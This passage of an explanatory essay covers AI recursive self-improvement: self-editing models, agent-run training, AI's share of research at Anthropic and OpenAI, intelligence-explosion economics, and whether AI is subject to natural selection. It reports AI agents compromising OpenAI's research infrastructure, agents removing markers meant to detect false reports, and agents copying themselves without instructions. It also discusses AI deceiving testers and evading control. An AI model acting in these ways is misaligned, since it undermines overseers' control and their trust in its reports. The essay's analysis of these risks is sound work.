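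Fan and colleagues emphasise that each submitted edit was better than the one before. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Three unrelated attempts would each improve on the last by chance one time in six. A better test of recursion would have the edited model run the next session on itself, which they leave for later work.

They also tested whether the model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with strong random noise, after which it solved no problems. The undamaged model then examined the copy, told only that some values were corrupt. It found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix, and capped all the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would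 have raised it to 55.0%, so the model had correctly identified the damage but changed too many matrices. The copy also recovered most of its ability to answer questions about images, which nobody had used to guide the repair. Unlike an animal that heals itself, the damaged copy relied on an undamaged model to diagnose and repair it.

Smaller versions of the same model did badly. The two-billion-weight model made no edit. The four- and nine-billion models added random noise to their weights, and the nine-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, though each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. Random changes can work for bacteria because most of the changes can fail without harming the population, but a model that can test itself only 20 times needs a good idea of what to change.

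### Agents that run the training

AI agents can now manage a whole series of training runs. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that post-trained a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks. The system entered a public competition run by the chip company NVIDIA, in which participants trained the same model to solve logic puzzles.

People prepared a working base model, training code and data. Each round then went as follows:

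1. Eight agents each received a fresh copy of this starting package. One left it unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change.
2. The agents edited the code and data, launched the training, fixed failures and tested the results.
3. Another agent collected the results and checked the competition's leaderboard.
4. A final agent wrote the plan for the next round, including a list of dead ends to avoid. It could not alter the rules that people had written for it.

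| Round | Score on the system's own test | Leaderboard score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Better training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combined earlier improvements |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | More practice on the weakest type of puzzle |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalanced the types of puzzle |

The system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87. No person intervened between preparing the package and submitting the final model. But the starting package already scored 0.80, so the agents added 0.06.

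In the third round, the agents raised the score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. This raised their internal test score to a record, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. In another run, they gave equations less weight, and the leaderboard score did not fall. The planning agent concluded that higher scores on the internal test no longer meant a better model. For the fourth round, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score while improving the leaderboard score.

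Shi and colleagues call this discovery rather than mere optimisation. A good researcher would do what the agents did, and many systems that improve against a fixed measure never do. But people had already told the agents in the rules that the leaderboard took precedence and that a gap between the two scores was a warning, so the agents only had to work out when their test had become misleading. They also consulted the same leaderboard throughout, which could have favoured changes that suited its particular puzzles. A fresh set of puzzles would show more accurately how much the model had improved.

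Each round started from the same weights, which made the results comparable, and lessons passed from one round to the next only through the written plan. An older design, in which specialised agents passed unfinished work to each other, had failed because accidental differences accumulated along with the intended ones. The model being trained did none of the research. It got better at logic puzzles, but the agents that trained it did not change, so this was automated training rather than recursive self-improvement.

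*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a system that gives agents somewhat more control, letting them revise both the training recipe and the diagnostic tools they use to interpret each run. In a software-engineering experiment, the system outperformed a human-designed recipe by 4.39 points. Shi and colleagues' system has also post-trained models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but without a human result for comparison.

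### How much of the work AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that build the largest models use earlier models throughout the process of building new ones, and have gone furthest in the *build* phase. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

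More code does not mean equally more progress, and Anthropic says the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

People still have to check the work. An expert quoted by Der Spiegel (2026) argues that AI judges its own results poorly, and that developers have to review its code line by line because it too often invents things that don't work. But Anthropic reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often. Claude also reviews every proposed code change, and in a test on past code it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website.

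In the *run* phase, agents are especially good at finding out why something broke. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the cause in about two hours by testing one setting after another. This would normally take two or three days. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now attend the office hours where several teams help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

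Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, and could do better with more time. The test is a good measure of optimisation when the goal is fixed and a computer can check the result. The latest result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its next model 52 times faster, because experts have already spent a lot of time on the code for large models, and much of the work lies outside that code.

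The best evidence on *design* comes from an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how well can a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one? Researchers score a method by how much of a gap it closes:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's score alone, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

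The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. They also had far more time, ten times the 80 hours that two people working 40 hours each would have spent. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic uses, so the agents were much better at raising the score than at finding a method that works in general, much like the coding agents that improved mainly on the benchmark used to select them.

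How well AI chooses what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed other Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It picked the model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. But the selection was the same for every model, so the rise is a better sign of progress than either percentage alone.

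OpenAI's measurements also show agents doing much of the work while people direct it. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours of agent work on a failed approach count the same as eight hours on a successful one.

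The agents often need help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers ran more experiments per person than ever before, but OpenAI also had more computing power, so the agents don't account for all of the increase.

High-level planning, part of the *decide* phase, made up a very small share of the text OpenAI's agents produced. This share probably understates planning's importance, since a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system.

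They used that last power in July 2026, after agents compromised the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security. In August it restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

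### How closed is the loop?

Researchers have proposed scales for comparing such systems. Chen and colleagues ask who validates an improvement:

- *Human in the loop*: a person reviews each change.
- *Human on the loop*: a test or model judges each change automatically, while people audit the results and decide what to release.
- *Closed loop*: the system proposes, validates and applies changes without human review.

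Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey are in the middle group on the first axis. A second axis records whether the improvement is to a system's behaviour while in use, its training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. Companies' internal work is visible only when they publish it, so the survey may miss some of the most advanced systems.

A system's category also depends on how much of its history one counts. A-Evolve-Training was a closed loop during its four rounds, because nobody reviewed the changes. Over the whole project it was human on the loop, because people built the starting package, wrote the rules and chose the competition. OpenAI's research intern is closer to human in the loop on long tasks, where people often intervene.

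A September 2026 paper on "the last AI built by humans", described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, proposes a five-level scale in which people lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, the AI system increasingly identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it improves the way it improves itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to a system that builds skills for robots. It places the system on the first three levels and does not claim that it reaches the fifth.

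On this scale, A-Evolve-Training is somewhere in the middle, because its agents found a weakness in their approach and changed their plan. SEAL is harder to place because its outer loop improves the way the model improves itself, which seems to belong at the top, but the model only learns to write better notes for a training method it can't change. A single level can't show both how deep a change goes and how much of the process it covers.

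The scales also leave out something that matters for recursion, which is whether the improved system carries out the next round:

| System | What the AI changes | What people provide | Does the improved system do the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | How it writes training material | Passages, questions and update method | Yes |
| Self-editing Qwen3.5 | Some of its own weights | Practice problems, tools and tests | No, each session starts from the original |
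| A-Evolve-Training | The training recipe | Base model, starting recipe and rules | No, separate agents do the research |
| Research at Anthropic and OpenAI | Most of the code at Anthropic, and many experiments at both | Priorities and final decisions | Yes, together with people |

The last row comes closest to recursive self-improvement in the sense used here. Claude helps build new versions of Claude, which Anthropic's staff then use in their work. The loop is incomplete because people choose the direction and decide which results to trust. For Chen and colleagues, the most consequential step is a closed loop in which a system also rewrites its own definition of "better". A-Evolve-Training took a small step in that direction when it stopped relying on its internal test, but it still had a leaderboard it could not rewrite.

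Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the five-level paper describes a gradual handover from people to AI, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

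## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Even full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, might never speed up. Suppose an AI system takes a year to build a successor that is 10% better at everything, including AI research. If the next 10% improvement takes 10% more work, the successor will also need a year, and progress will continue at a steady pace.

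In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that the machine could design a better one and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this assumes the process can repeat, with each new machine designing the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion is not certain. Each machine may be a better designer than the last, but it also faces a harder problem, because its predecessors have already used the easier ideas.

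### A model of the loop

Economists have a formula for this contest, based on work by Charles Jones in the 1990s on technological progress in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup> / *A*<sup>*β*</sup>

*A* is the quality of the software, measured for example by how many AI researchers of a given ability a fixed set of chips can run. *E* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* rises. With a fixed number of human researchers, *E* stays constant while *A* rises, so growth slows.

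If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency *A* lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A* and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>. Progress therefore accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, which is the same as the returns parameter *r* = *λ*/*β* being above 1.

When *λ* is 1, *r* is the number of times the software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of the software then takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before. If *r* = 2, that is 1.41 times as much, but the workforce has doubled, so the work takes 1.41 / 2 = 0.71 times as long. If *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, and a workforce twice as large needs twice as long. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, this gives:

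| Doubling | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| All five | 34 months | 5 years | 31 years |

If *r* stayed at 2, the software would double infinitely many times within 41 months. Nobody expects this, because *r* must fall as software approaches physical limits, but a great deal could change before then.

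A loop with *r* below 1 could also be fast for a while. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### Estimates of *r*

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, examined the history of research. According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, keeping up the same rate of progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took substantially more research effort over time. In the model, this means that *β* is above zero.

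Ideas can get harder to find even when *r* is above 1. This happened in computer hardware, for which Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 7, although they think it may be too high. By that estimate, the cost of computing power halved about seven times each time total spending on hardware research doubled. Cheaper chips could not do the research themselves, so progress didn't explode.

AIDE²'s direct test of recursive gain was inconclusive, so researchers mostly estimate *r* from the period when people did the research. They divide the rate at which software efficiency doubled by the rate at which research effort doubled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year while the staff of leading AI companies doubled about 1.24 times a year, which gives an *r* of about 1.07.

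*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures effort by the number of published papers. The table compares its results with Tadepalli's and with an earlier estimate for chess programs. The ranges are 90% intervals for Ho and Whitfill and 95% intervals for the others.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
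| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one range lies entirely above 1, and it depends on a count of language papers. This is a weak measure because it misses work in other fields, such as computer vision, that language-model research borrows from. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the apparent software progress may have depended on having more chips. Eth and Davidson put *r* at roughly 1 to 4 from the historical evidence, but lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips stays fixed.

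Chan and colleagues calculate what the higher estimates would imply. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. But a *λ* of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. With the same *r* and a *λ* of 1, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

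With people and AI sharing the research, as they do now, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would accelerate without extra staff or chips if each additional point on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. Their estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much faster they work, so it is as uncertain as the laboratories' own productivity figures. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two members of the team list several things that could stop an acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

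### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing uses chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, adding AI researchers may only lengthen the queue of untested ideas.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips eventually limits research, however many researchers there are.

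Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ*, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. The more easily it can replace labour, the more the companies should have increased their computing power per employee. This comparison gave a *σ* of 2.58, so labour could replace chips quite easily.

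Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, which counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. These experiments get more expensive as the models grow. The estimate of *σ* was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no figures for how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong.

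Ho and Whitfill work out a case in between, where *σ* equals 1. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the contribution to research, so increasing labour alone has a third of the effect. That would cut *r* for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

Tadepalli's 2026 model uses a *σ* of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. That figure comes from an earlier model of automation and concerns the chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so his results may make an explosion seem too likely.

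The main reply is that AI researchers could learn more from smaller experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the answer is clear. Changes to a harness need no large training run. But some methods work only at large scale, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* adds that research competes with paying customers for AI companies' data centres.

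### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a simple rule for what happens when only part of a job gets faster, called Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days of that work ten times as fast. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 20 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5.

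Anthropic has already run into this problem. As Claude wrote more code, the people who had to review it became the new bottleneck.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) adds that AI's effect on research depends on how much of the work AI does, how productive it is, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law assumes the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which doing more of the fast work can never make up for the slow work. In practice it sometimes can, for instance if a thorough automatic check leaves less for a person to review.

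The more important reply is that *p*, the share of the work AI can do, rises over time. Tadepalli estimates how quickly it might rise from METR's measurements of the longest software and research tasks that AI models can complete half the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. In the example, the first doubling would cut the 20 days of human work to 8 and raise the maximum speed-up from 5 to about 12. The second would cut the human work to 3.2 days and raise the maximum speed-up to about 31. This assumes that people are needed only because some tasks are too long for AI. Being able to complete longer tasks would not help AI with a short decision that it makes badly.

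Automating more tasks isn't enough either, because with a fixed number of chips and no gain in efficiency, AI would have to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Tadepalli therefore finds that an explosion needs both a rapidly shrinking share of human work and rapidly improving efficiency. He calculates a separate returns parameter for each, and both must be above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for automation and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, so measuring it better would help most.

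### Unreliable evaluators

A faster loop also needs an evaluator that can still tell real gains from reward hacking, as Live Science notes.

Identifying useful changes gets harder as good ideas become rarer. Suppose a test accepts 90% of useful changes and 5% of useless ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposed changes are useful, the test accepts 90 of those and 45 useless ones, so two thirds of the accepted changes help. Later, perhaps only 10 in 1,000 are useful. The same test then accepts 9 useful changes and about 50 useless ones, so only 15% of the accepted changes help. A larger AI workforce would produce more proposals but would not raise this percentage. Testing each change more thoroughly would raise it, but that takes more computing power, so a shortage of chips would make the problem worse.

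Some measures of progress in AI research are hard to game. If a new method trains a model to the same accuracy in half the time, others can check by repeating the run. This is a good reason to expect faster progress in efficiency than in research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues consider a related possibility, that AI systems become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving nearly as much at other valuable work. Self-improvement could then accelerate on those benchmarks while people outside the laboratories noticed little change.

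### Hardware and real-world testing

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science it was "nonsense" to expect an AI to start producing better and better AIs by itself. In his view, true recursive self-improvement would also require a system to improve its own training and hardware, and to test itself "exhaustively in real world settings".

AI can already do some of the work of improving how AI is trained. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, spent months reducing the time needed to train a small chatbot to just over two hours. He then handed the work to an AI agent, which cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes in a week, according to Hindustan Times. The agent's changes were ordinary, such as better starting values, but Karpathy had missed them.

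Hardware limits AI progress, but progress may be able to accelerate without more of it. Halving the computing power that software needs has much the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and it doesn't require a new factory. AI could also speed up hardware research without doing all of it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and it is better evidence that partial automation in other sectors could matter than it is for the six-year timing.

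Bentley's point about real-world testing is harder to answer. An AI system can test a faster training method inside a data centre, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, no system, however intelligent, can quickly find out what a drug does over decades of use. So AI could improve quickly at AI research while its progress in medicine still depends on slow trials.

### Generation time in machines and organisms

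Each round of improvement also takes time. The growth formula treats improvement as continuous, but a successor can't help with research until it has been built. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, by analogy with population growth. He shows that if no round can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so capability can't become infinite. Progress could still accelerate, because each round could bring a larger gain than the last.

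Training a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut each run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the model. Rewriting a harness is much quicker, and AIDE² completed about 12 rewrites a day.

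Generation time matters just as much in biology. Suppose one bacterium among 300 million has a mutation that gives it 10% more descendants per generation than its neighbours. Unless its line dies out early by chance, its descendants would make up half the population after about 205 generations. That would take about a month in Lenski's flasks, but about 5,000 years in humans, at 25 years per generation.

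A useful mutation tends to appear sooner in a larger population. At the rate Luria and Delbrück measured for virus resistance, about three mutations per billion cells per division, a population of 300 million would produce a resistant cell about once a generation. A population of 3 million would take about 110 generations to produce one.

Evolvability, a population's capacity to produce useful heritable variation, can partly make up for a small population size. A 100-fold increase in the mutation rate would let the smaller population produce a resistant cell as quickly as the larger one, but it would also make harmful mutations more common. The *Pseudomonas* lineage that evolved a fast-mutating gene avoided most of that harm because the increase mainly affected one spot where mutations were useful.

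Better evolvability doesn't shorten a generation or provide more food. In Lenski's E. coli experiment, fitness has kept rising, but the daily transfers still set the number of generations and the glucose still limits the population. By contrast, an AI system that makes its software more efficient can run more copies on the same chips and perhaps train its successor sooner.

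## Whether AI is already subject to natural selection

If some AI systems leave more copies than others, the inherited traits that help them do so will spread, including traits that nobody wanted. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In 2026 a group of biologists and AI researchers debated with a philosopher in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) how close AI is to evolving in this way.

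### Does selection make AI selfish?

The dispute grew out of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. There are many AI systems, some are more successful than others, and people keep and copy features of the successful ones. Lewontin's three conditions therefore hold.
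2. Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Altruism evolves only in special cases, such as between relatives, and those cases probably won't cover AI systems more capable than people.
3. Competition pushes companies and governments to use the most effective agents and to leave more decisions to them.
4. The agents that spread will therefore tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but deny that selfishness follows. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and owners often kill a dog that attacks people or stop it from breeding. Dog breeding meets all three conditions but produces nearly the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. But the difference matters a great deal for predicting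 which traits will spread, since the results of breeding depend on what breeders want.

AI is domesticated by this standard because people control its reproduction, but that doesn't make it safe. An army could select AI systems that kill efficiently, as people have bred some dogs to fight.

Competition between companies doesn't necessarily favour dangerous products either. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well. The comparison is weaker still because an AI agent may harm people other than its buyers, whereas an airline's customers are at risk themselves if a plane is unsafe.

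### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich also argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's later work, which places populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how closely copies resemble the original, whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Bacteria evolving in a flask are a clear case of Darwinian evolution, while most computer viruses are a marginal one because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

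AI development differs from clear cases of natural selection in three ways. Developers often make large changes at once instead of many small ones. Companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. And people with some understanding of the system choose both which changes to make and which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the choice of which versions to keep the most important, because even random changes will lead towards whatever the people choosing want.

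### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in PNAS in April 2026. In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the standard for fitness and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

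On Boudry's account, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder case because people chose the coding benchmarks that largely decide which agents reproduce. Tierra is a contained ecosystem, where parasites evolved without anyone rewarding them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating and deception, even in very simple systems. This doesn't require high intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates mammals, as HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* notes. An evolving AI could therefore become dangerous well before it matched human abilities.

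Three researchers warn that evolvable AI could be a new major transition in evolution, like the origin of complex cells. They see early signs of this in teams of agents that begin to work as larger units. But according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, two conditions are still missing, because people still maintain AI systems and deployment rules limit open-ended evolution. Boudry notes that Hendrycks already regards competition between AI companies as Darwinian selection, whereas the three researchers say only that AI is getting close to Darwinian evolution.

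### What AI could inherit and borrow

AI evolution could be much faster than biological evolution for three reasons:

- *Inheritance of acquired traits.* An agent that discovers a better way to search a database can save it in memory, and every copy made from that agent starts with it.
- *Designed variation.* Mutations are random, but a language model could work out what it needs in order to survive and copy itself, then look for code that does it, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains.
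- *Transfer of working parts.* An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, and developers can attach it to other copies of the same model. They can also merge two related models, most simply by averaging their weights. Bacteria similarly pick up resistance genes from other lineages.

Most of these features make AI evolution *less* Darwinian, according to Boudry and Friederich. Both sides can be right, because a process can produce adaptations faster while selection explains less of them. Whose purpose the design serves matters more. Changes designed by developers will mostly suit developers, but if an agent designs changes that help it spread, foresight makes the ecosystem scenario worse. Boudry and Friederich would not call that blind evolution, since the agent would be directing it, but they agree that such cases should be taken seriously.

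### Are AI systems like dogs?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could make them better at deceiving people and evading control, whereas selecting cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping.

Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. In his view, a drive for self-preservation has to be programmed or evolve through thousands of generations of blind selection, and doesn't come automatically with ability.

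The chess example shows that a program can be skilled and still controllable, but a chess program can only choose moves. A coding agent can sometimes interfere with the evidence people use to judge it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did this when they removed the markers meant to detect false reports, and they didn't need a drive for self-preservation to do it.

### Testing the arguments on a model release

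Suppose a company trains five versions of a model, tests them and releases the best one. It copies that version's weights to thousands of servers, and its next model inherits some of the version's weights, training data or code. The versions vary mainly because developers trained them differently. Staff choose which version to release, guided by test results and what customers are likely to want.

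Hendrycks is right that this roughly meets Lewontin's conditions. One version leaves many copies and a successor, and the other four leave none. But Boudry and Friederich are right that people do the selecting, which makes this breeding rather than natural selection. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, but OpenAI says that people still decide what to release.

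Breeding can still go wrong. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare catastrophic failures. If the selected version failed disastrously in one of every million tasks, testing it on 10,000 independent tasks would have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. Over a billion tasks in use, it would fail this way about 1,000 times.

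Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by their looks and behavior, knowing nothing about their genes. This is true but not very reassuring, since he and Friederich themselves mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

A rare failure that slips through testing is not an adaptation. It didn't help the version get chosen, so selection won't make it more common. But a hidden trait can spread if it improves a model's chances of being built on. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden tendency to game tests, and their successors inherit it. If the tendency doesn't affect which models developers build on, the share should stay at around 10%. If it doubles a model's chance of having a successor, the share rises to 18% after one round and 78% after five, even if no developer wants this and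 the models have no desires at all.

Boudry and Friederich argue that such a trait could build up over generations only if designers failed to notice it and select against it. Boudry adds that AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive, so the behaviour seems to be a disadvantage. But retraining works only on deception the company detects, and it could also favour versions that hide it better. The outcome therefore depends on how well the tests detect deception. Neither side measures this, though it seems more useful than debating whether to call the process domestication.

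### When many people do the selecting

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for holding people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that the company, the platform and the criminals are all still breeders. Medieval farmers also developed crops without central control, and he expects varied human preferences to produce many kinds of AI rather than a single selfish type.

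The three situations compare as follows:

| | Company releases a model | Many people modify a published model | Agents copy themselves unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of what? | Weights, training data and code | Weights, adapters and merged models | Weights, harness and memory |
| What varies? | Mostly what developers change | The same, in more directions | Whatever the agents change, plus any errors |
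| Who selects? | Staff, guided by tests and customers | Users, platforms and competitors | Nobody |
| Scenario | Breeder | Disputed | Ecosystem |

Boudry is probably right about the middle column, as long as people decide which models to keep. But selection can do a lot of harm even with people in charge, as his comparison between AI bred to hold attention and cigarettes designed to be addictive shows.

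There is less disagreement about the last column. Boudry also thinks it would be dangerous for AI systems to "go feral", or reproduce without human supervision, and finds it plausible that some eventually will. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI agents have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. Copying alone would leave such agents in the same marginal position as most computer viruses. To evolve, they would also need heritable differences that affected how many copies they left, over many generations.

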